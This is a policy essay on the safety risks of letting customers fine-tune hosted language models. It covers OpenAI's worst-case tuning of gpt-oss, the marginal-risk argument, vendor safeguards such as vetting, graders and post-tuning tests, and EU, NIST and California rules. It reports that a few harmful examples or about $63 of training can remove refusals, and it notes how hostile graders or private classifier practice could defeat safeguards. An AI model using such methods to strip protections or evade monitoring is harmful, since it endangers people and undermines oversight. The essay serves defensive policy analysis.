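For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. It used reinforcement learning to train a biology version that could browse the web. It trained the cybersecurity version as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into practice systems. It then compared both versions with other open-weight models and with hosted models, including o3.

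Unlike most tests of lost protections, this one measured how good the answers could get, which is much closer to what a government or a worried citizen wants to know. It also did more than remove refusals. An attacker with money and skill might use training to add ability, which a test that only removed the released model's refusals would miss.

The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" in both fields. "High" is a level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release it.

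The reasoning is sensible, but every step depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The company built the model, trained the worst-case version, set the threshold and had an interest in the release. The result also depends on how strong OpenAI's attack was. A better-funded team, or one working a year later with better training methods and tools, might get more out of the same weights. Those weights will still be available after OpenAI retires o3 on December 11, 2026.

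The study does not directly cover customers of a hosted service. But a vendor could run the same kind of test before opening a hosted model to fine-tuning, and the results might well be more worrying because the starting model would usually be stronger.

### Whether a misuser could go elsewhere

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen without it. The same argument applies to fine-tuning access. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download an open-weight one and train away its protections, as the TamperBench results showed. If the modified model is as useful as a tuned hosted model, closing the vendor's fine-tuning service would inconvenience honest customers while doing little to slow misuse.

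How good the alternative is depends on two delays. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months; call that number $\ell$. The hosted models that customers can tune also trail the best, by $k$ months. A misuser who tunes a hosted model then has a lead over one who downloads a model of roughly

$$\text{lead} = \ell - k \text{ months}.$$

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after its release, so the service offered more than open-weight models did if those models were over three months behind. By December 2026, $k$ was about 20 months for GPT-4.1 and 16 for GPT-5. If open-weight models trailed by six months, for example, the service's lead would be negative in both cases, and a misuser would do better to download a model. By this measure, most of the marginal risk from OpenAI's service had disappeared before the company finished closing it.

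This way of counting is too simple because it treats ability as a single quantity that rises with time. The lag in general ability wouldn't show, for example, that an open-weight model was close to the best hosted models at programming but far behind in biology. Such a gap would be more likely if the model's developer had filtered biological text out of the pretraining data.

Few people who can download a model as large as Kimi K3 have the hardware to run it, let alone train it, whereas a hosted fine-tuning service supplies both the model and the hardware. Renting hardware partly solves this problem. By May 2026 Microsoft was offering DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Kimi model on Foundry, and teaching customers how to tune open-source reasoning models there. But someone who rents from a large cloud company to misuse a model has an account that can be investigated, which removes much of the attraction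 of open weights. For a person with little money or skill, the best realistic alternative to a tuned hosted model may be a much smaller open-weight one.

The main reply to the marginal-risk argument concerns the strongest models. If a vendor opened its flagship to fine-tuning on release day, $k$ would be zero and the misuser's lead would be the whole of $\ell$. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals released more dangerous ability in larger models, because those models contained more knowledge. This suggests why the lead could matter. Even if it lasted only a few months, it would consist of abilities that no open-weight model yet had and that defenders had had the least time to prepare for.

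That lead would last only until open-weight models caught up. The same misuser could then use those instead, so the extra harm from tuning a given flagship is concentrated in its first months. A vendor adds the most to what a misuser can do if it opens its best model to fine-tuning at once, and little if it waits until comparable open weights exist. None of the vendors in the table appears to have explained its delay this way, and OpenAI gave different reasons for winding down.

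Comparing each release only with what is already available also allows risk to accumulate, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more dangerous than the last, and each truthfully calls its own contribution marginal. The tenth model is about 63% more dangerous than the original baseline ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities describes one such step. The finding was reasonable grounds for thinking that this release changed little, but it can't show that the level open-weight models had already reached was acceptable.

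This argument applies only to people who set out to misuse a model. It is no reason to accept an unintended loss of protections. A pupil using a school's chatbot isn't looking for the best way to get a harmful answer and wouldn't download another model if this one refused, so the alternative for that pupil is the same chatbot with its protections intact.

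## Policy options for vendors and governments

Debates about AI regulation often separate open-weight models from hosted ones, because only a hosted model stays under its vendor's control after release. In a January 2024 policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues argued that fine-tuning access makes this distinction less useful. They had recently found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. They advised policymakers then considering export controls on open-weight models to pay less attention to how a company releases its model and more to how people use it.

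### How close hosted models come to open ones

The brief's more cautious claim is that fine-tuning access brings a hosted model's risks closer to those of an open-weight model. Later experiments support this, since researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stop refusing harmful requests. The brief also claims that the two kinds of model carry the same risks, which would follow only if refusals were a hosted model's sole protection.

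The vendor of a tuned model can still monitor requests and close the account. Suppose its monitoring has an independent chance $q$ of catching each harmful exchange, and it closes the account the first time. Someone who needs $n$ harmful answers then gets all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a vendor has only a 1% chance of cutting off access before answering each question, a person with a single question succeeds 99% of the time, but a project that needs 200 answers succeeds about 13% of the time. The 13% is probably too low, because a customer who finds wording that works can reuse it. Still, the power to revoke access matters a lot for long projects and very little for one-off questions, and the vendor can't take back answers it has already given. With open weights, no vendor can interrupt either kind of use.

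In the first draft of its guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that hosted fine-tuning limits a developer's options for preventing people from bypassing refusals, while sharing the weights limits its options for monitoring and responding to misuse, according to a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued for judging risk along a gradient of access, with hosted fine-tuning as a separate step between ordinary use and access to the weights.

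A gradient of access is more accurate than a choice between "open" and "closed", but it leaves out how capable the model is. A vendor that let customers fine-tune its flagship model would offer more capability than any open-weight model, along with the hardware to run it. That could pose a greater risk than another open-weight release when the user has a single dangerous question and no hardware.

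In their brief, Henderson and colleagues conceded that hosted models might be better suited to future safeguards, though with some loss of privacy. OpenAI later added a check on models after fine-tuning, which stopped Bowen and colleagues' GPT-4o jobs but not the hostile jobs in Egler and colleagues' study. So the brief was right that vendors had not yet solved the problem, but it gave too little weight to their ability to improve a hosted service after launch.

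### Notice, shared tools and legal protection

Henderson and colleagues wanted vendors to warn customers that fine-tuning may undo a model's protections. A warning takes little effort, and it would help a school that had no reason to suspect its tutoring chatbot had become less safe. Test results would help more, because a customer who learns that the model fulfilled 32% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning, up from 6% before, can retrain it, add a filter or abandon the project. OpenAI already shows customers the results of its safety tests. Neither warnings nor test results would stop a customer who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals.

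The brief also urged companies to share their safety tools so that customers could restore protections after training. It found that most companies kept these tools private even when they released the model. Sharing matters most for open-weight models, because on a hosted service the vendor can restore protections itself without revealing its data. One tool already shared is Meta's Llama Guard, a safety classifier that anyone can download. The drawback of publishing a classifier is that misusers can practise evading it in private. Publishing refusal data is less of a concern, since anyone can find out what a model refuses by asking it.

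Outside researchers who test a fine-tuning service may have to submit files that break the vendor's terms, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Henderson and colleagues asked governments to push for legal protections (safe harbours) for people who do this work responsibly. They also wanted guidelines on publication, because they had seen researchers publish detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites.

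The second public draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes what a safe harbour could contain. A developer would publish a policy on how to report flaws and promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow it in good faith. NIST also suggests giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. These recommendations are voluntary, and a company's promise would not bind a prosecutor.

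A safe harbour also does little for researchers who have no fine-tuning access. Since May 2026, a university group that had never fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's platform has been unable to start, even if the law fully protects it.

### Withholding or delaying access

A vendor that offers no fine-tuning prevents customers from using its service to train away a model's protections, whether deliberately or by accident. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 and later models on its own platform and is phasing it out for older ones, though the company gave commercial reasons.

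If vendors withdraw fine-tuning access, customers with narrow, repetitive tasks lose the most. Researchers lose too. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, and outsiders can't run that experiment on a model if its vendor doesn't offer fine-tuning. Some customers will also move to rival vendors or to open-weight models, which come with no monitoring.

That last effect could cancel some of the benefit. Let $b$ be the share of hosted customers who unknowingly weaken their model's protections, $a$ the corresponding share among people who train open-weight models, and $s$ the share of hosted customers who switch to open weights when the service closes. Closing the service increases the number of weakened models if

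$$s \times a > b.$$

With hypothetical rates of 5% for $b$ and 15% for $a$, the number rises if more than a third of customers switch. Nobody has measured these rates in real businesses. But GPT-4o-mini became slightly safer on average after ordinary training on OpenAI's service, while open-weight models became less safe after the same kind of training. So $a$ may well be larger than $b$.

As a compromise, OpenAI and Google have both limited fine-tuning access to weaker or older models. The delay reduces what a misuser gains by deliberately removing the protections, because comparable open-weight models may exist by the time customers can fine-tune the vendor's model. It does not stop customers from weakening the protections by accident, and could make that problem worse if the older model's safety training was less thorough.

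Customers who fine-tune an older base model also have to repeat the fine-tuning sooner, because the model will be retired sooner. Microsoft's service offers fine-tuning of the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI will remove from its own interface on December 11, 2026.

It would make more sense for a vendor to allow fine-tuning of a model once open-weight models with their refusals removed match it on tests of dangerous knowledge, not just general ability. A fixed delay, such as a year, would be easy to announce but hard to justify.

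### Vetting customers

Microsoft offers GPT-5 fine-tuning by invitation and tells interested customers to contact their account team. Its June documentation listed o4-mini on the same service without that condition or any explanation for the difference. OpenAI had earlier restricted o4-mini fine-tuning on its own platform to verified organizations.

Vetting customers reduces deliberate removal of protections by keeping out people who won't give their names and making those who get in easier to trace. It also makes other safeguards more practical by limiting the number of fine-tuning jobs. If 200 invited customers run ten jobs each, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives human reviewers only about 20 false alarms to investigate.

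Vetting establishes who the customer is, but other people may use the model. An approved company can put its tuned model in a product open to the public, and an employee or someone who steals the company's password can also use the model. NIST's draft suggests limiting risky features to lower-risk users and to contexts that are easier to monitor. For fine-tuning, a vendor could approve a specific use, such as sorting tickets internally, and require a new review before the customer offers the model to the public.

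Vetting customers puts small and new companies and universities at a disadvantage, because they seldom have a Microsoft account team. A vendor that chooses its customers in private can also turn away a competitor and cite caution as the reason. Published criteria, a way to appeal and a separate route for researchers would help with both problems. Vetting won't prevent unintended loss of RLHF protections, because a reputable hospital can accidentally weaken a model's refusals as easily as any other customer.

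### Controlling the training

A vendor that runs the fine-tuning can restrict how it is done, most easily by fixing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps at safe values. Kim and colleagues found that better settings can prevent much of the unintended loss of RLHF protections, so this restriction mainly helps honest customers. It inconveniences them little, though some unusual tasks will need settings that the vendor doesn't allow.

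A spending limit is much less useful as a safeguard, because removing a model's refusals can cost far less than the limit. Zhan and colleagues estimated that the training that removed GPT-4's refusals would cost about $63. To protect customers from surprise bills, Microsoft's service pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can then resume it without any further limit.

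The vendor can also accept graders instead of example answers for the model to copy. Microsoft and OpenAI have both done this for reasoning models, although Microsoft presents the method as a way to improve reasoning, not as a safety measure. The model seems to lose little of its protection when the customer is honest and the grader is sensible. A hostile customer could still reward harmful behaviour, so the vendor has to review the grader as well as the prompts.

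Vendors can review some kinds of grader more easily than others. Microsoft lets customers grade answers by comparing them with a reference text, running a short program, or giving scoring instructions to another model. A reviewer can read the text, program or instructions before the job starts. Microsoft is also testing graders that run on the customer's own server, which help customers with complicated scoring systems but hide the scoring rules from the vendor. A cautious vendor would allow these only for vetted customers.

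### Checking the result

A vendor can require every fine-tuning job to include some of the vendor's safety data, then test the tuned model before release. Both steps mainly reduce unintended loss of safety protections. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, mixing in examples of refusals made tuned models safer but did not fully restore their original safety, so the vendor still needs to test them. OpenAI and Microsoft both test tuned models before customers can deploy them.

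Vendors could start testing for safety during fine-tuning. During reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft automatically evaluates the model at regular intervals on the customer's validation data, which measures how well it does the customer's task. Adding a fixed set of safety questions to these evaluations would show when the protections began to weaken, and the customer could keep an earlier version of the model. This would take a little more computing time, and false alarms would force some customers to wait or retrain. Companies that train models to analyse malware or hate speech would have false alarms most often, so they would need a human to review their cases.

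Some vendors may prefer to monitor the model in use rather than intervene in training. Monitoring can reduce both risks, since a classifier may catch a harmful answer whether or not the customer meant to remove the model's refusals. But it works only once someone is using the model, and it requires the vendor to process customers' private exchanges. NIST's draft recommends scanning with inexpensive automated methods first and having people review only what those methods flag, partly to protect privacy.

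| Option | Deliberate removal | Unintended loss | Main cost | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold fine-tuning | Stops it on this service | Stops it on this service | Customers move to rivals or open weights, and researchers lose access | OpenAI, for GPT-5 and later on its own platform |
| Offer only weaker or older models | Reduces what a misuser gains | No reduction, possibly an increase | Lower quality and earlier retraining | OpenAI and Google |
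| Admit vetted customers | Reduces it | Little effect | Shuts out small companies and many researchers | Microsoft for GPT-5, OpenAI for o4-mini |
| Restrict the form of training | Reduces it somewhat | Reduces it, especially with safe settings | Rules out some legitimate tasks | Microsoft and OpenAI, with graders only for reasoning models |
| Require safety data and a fresh test | Catches some cases | Reduces it most directly | Delay, computing time and false alarms | OpenAI and Microsoft, for the test |
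| Monitor use | Limits long projects | Catches some harmful answers | Privacy | OpenAI |

The right combination of measures depends on the model. For a model that open-weight models already match, safe fine-tuning settings and a new safety test after tuning address most of the risks, and strict vetting would burden honest customers for little gain. For a newly released flagship, the greater worry is that customers will deliberately remove the protections. A vendor that wants to offer fine-tuning at that point should vet its customers, monitor them closely, and be able to show that the combination works, though nobody has published a test that would show this.

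### Who answers for a tuned model in Europe

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to assign responsibility for a model, because more than one company shapes the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the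 modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

On a hosted service, it isn't obvious whether the customer or the vendor modifies the model, because the customer chooses the data while the vendor runs the training and keeps the weights. Under a footnote, this is decided case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which points to the vendor. If the vendor is the modifier, the tuned version is still the vendor's model, and for a model with systemic risk, the vendor's duty to keep assessing and reducing that risk also covers the tuned version.

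If the customer counts as the modifier, it will almost never reach the one-third threshold that triggers provider duties. The original vendor must still manage the systemic risk of the model it put on the market. The Commission justifies shifting duties to a large modifier partly by arguing that the original provider couldn't have foreseen the change in risk. A vendor that sells fine-tuning could hardly claim this about its customers' ordinary jobs. So on either reading the vendor should probably be responsible for the loss of protections, though no court has confirmed this.

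The modifier is harder to identify in Microsoft's GPT-5 service. OpenAI developed the model, Microsoft runs the training, and an invited customer writes the grader. Microsoft may be the modifier if the test is who controls the weights, but its training would fall far below the compute threshold. The guidelines don't discuss such a case.

A provider can argue to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk and should be exempt from the extra duties, but the Commission won't accept safeguards such as refusals as the reason. Henderson and colleagues described OpenAI making a similar argument, that its models were not high-risk as long as the company took reasonable steps against misuse. The Commission's position fits the fine-tuning evidence much better. If $63 of training can remove a protection, a regulator shouldn't classify the model as though the protection were permanent.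 NIST's draft takes the same approach by defining dual-use models to include those that someone could easily modify to become dangerous.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, it has enforced these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the 2025 cut-off, so it gets no grace period.

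### Why a compute threshold misses the problem

The experiment on GPT-4 shows how far a small fine-tuning job falls below the Commission's one-third mark. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$ multiplied by the number of training tokens $D$. Both stages train the same model, so $N$ cancels. Zhan and colleagues' training run covered about 263,000 tokens. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4's pretraining, so take 10 trillion tokens as an illustration:

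$$\frac{N \times D_{\text{tuning}}}{N \times D_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{263{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000003\%.$$

The fine-tuning job would have to be almost 13 million times larger to reach one third of the illustrative total. A job that size would cost about $83 million at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. Google accepted at most 10 million examples in a file for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through a file that size would reach only 0.1% of the total.

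A customer who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if the model had a trillion parameters, the GPT-4 fine-tuning job would have used about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly one two-millionth of the threshold.

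The threshold is still reasonable for its purpose. The Commission uses it to decide when a modifier should document its training data, adopt a copyright policy and take responsibility for new abilities, which all relate somewhat to the amount of training. But a few hundred examples can remove a model's refusals, so the amount of training doesn't indicate whether they remain. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover the GPT-4 fine-tuning job would also cover nearly every business that has tuned a model, and most of them would have nothing useful to report.

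The guidelines leave some room for a test other than compute, because the underlying criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model. A large increase in systemic risk counts as such a change, even if the model has learned nothing new. A regulator could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model qualifies, regardless of how much compute was used. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third compute threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so a company below it could reasonably expect not to be treated as one.

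A better rule would base the duty on how tuning changes the model. If a tuned model's harmfulness rate exceeded the original's by more than an agreed amount, the vendor would have to repair the model or withhold it. The test would need a fixed set of requests and a fixed scorer, since changing either can change the result, and some requests would have to stay secret so that nobody could train for them. Hosted vendors could run the test automatically, but the rule would be much harder to enforce against people who download a model and tune it at home.

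### American rules

California's law on the most powerful models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is broader than the EU guidelines in that its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification. A vendor that gives customers fine-tuning access to a new frontier model (one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations) is therefore deploying it and must publish a transparency report no later than the launch. If the vendor's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

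The developer must publish a second report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version. Large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed that much. They have good reason to set a high threshold, because customers tuned hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service in its first months, and publishing a report on each would be impractical. A developer that opens an existing model to tuning some time after release may not have to publish a new report.

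SB 53 is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. Its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning that "the developer applies" afterwards. On one reading, a company that fine-tunes the model even briefly could have the whole total counted as its own. The more natural reading is that the duties fall on whoever used that much computing power in the first place. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post, argues that the law needs to be clearer about third-party modifications.

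California's SB 53 covers only extreme harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It would not apply to a school's weakened chatbot. When assessing extreme harm, a developer may discount information that people can already get in a similar form from a source such as a library, but not from another foundation model, even a rival's open-weight one. Under NIST's draft, by contrast, developers should also compare the risk with that of existing models. California's rule stops each release from raising the baseline for the next, but it means a developer is sometimes held responsible for help that a misuser could have found in another model.

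The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports could reveal serious misuse of a fine-tuned model that a vendor would otherwise not disclose. Because the law exempts them from public-records requests, the state might learn of a case long before independent researchers did. The law's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees but not outsiders who test the developer's service.

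NIST's draft deals with fine-tuning more directly than either law. It advises developers to consider when hosted fine-tuning is appropriate, since customers might train the model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. It also recommends using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and fine-tuning their own models when measuring what someone misusing them could achieve. Under that last recommendation, vendors would run something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss on hosted models too. But the guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, not customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

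### Whether customisation justifies the remaining risk

People who favour fine-tuning access can cite savings such as those AT&T reports on network analysis, and the value of tuned models for languages such as Kashmiri that general models handle poorly. They can also argue that if vendors refuse these customers, some will train open-weight models instead, and then no vendor will check the data, test the result or notice if something goes wrong.

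The case against offering fine-tuning access is partly that most customers now have little need for it. OpenAI says that prompting a newer model is cheaper and faster for many of the old uses, so the benefit of fine-tuning is only what it adds beyond a good prompt. The risks also fall on people who have no say in the decision. Vendors and their customers share the gains, while fraud victims and targets of attacks bear the harm.

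Both sides could accept the same rule and still disagree. Access is worth having if

$$B > \Delta p \times H,$$

where $B$ is the yearly benefit that customers couldn't get another way, $\Delta p$ is the increase in the yearly probability of a disaster, and $H$ is the cost of that disaster. Suppose 10,000 organizations each gain $50,000, so $B$ is $500 million. If the worst outcome costs $1 billion, access pays unless it raises the yearly probability by 50 percentage points. If the worst outcome is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, an increase of 0.05 points is enough to cancel the benefit, and nobody can measure a probability that finely.

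The disagreement is mostly about $\Delta p$ and $H$, and both depend on the model. For GPT-4.1 in late 2026, $\Delta p$ is probably close to zero, because a misuser can download something as good or better, so the case for letting customers fine-tune it is strong. For a new flagship with advanced knowledge of biology, neither number is known, and the companies best placed to estimate them would profit from access. It seems reasonable to ask such a company to produce its evidence before it allows fine-tuning, especially as most of its customers could manage with an older model for a few months.

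Unintended loss of protections should be weighed differently, because a vendor can prevent much of it with safe settings and a test before release. These cost little compared with the training itself, and they take nothing away from a customer who only wanted a model to sort tickets. If a vendor skips them and a pupil gets dangerous advice, the benefits of customisation don't excuse the vendor. The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so they don't determine who would have to pay for that harm.
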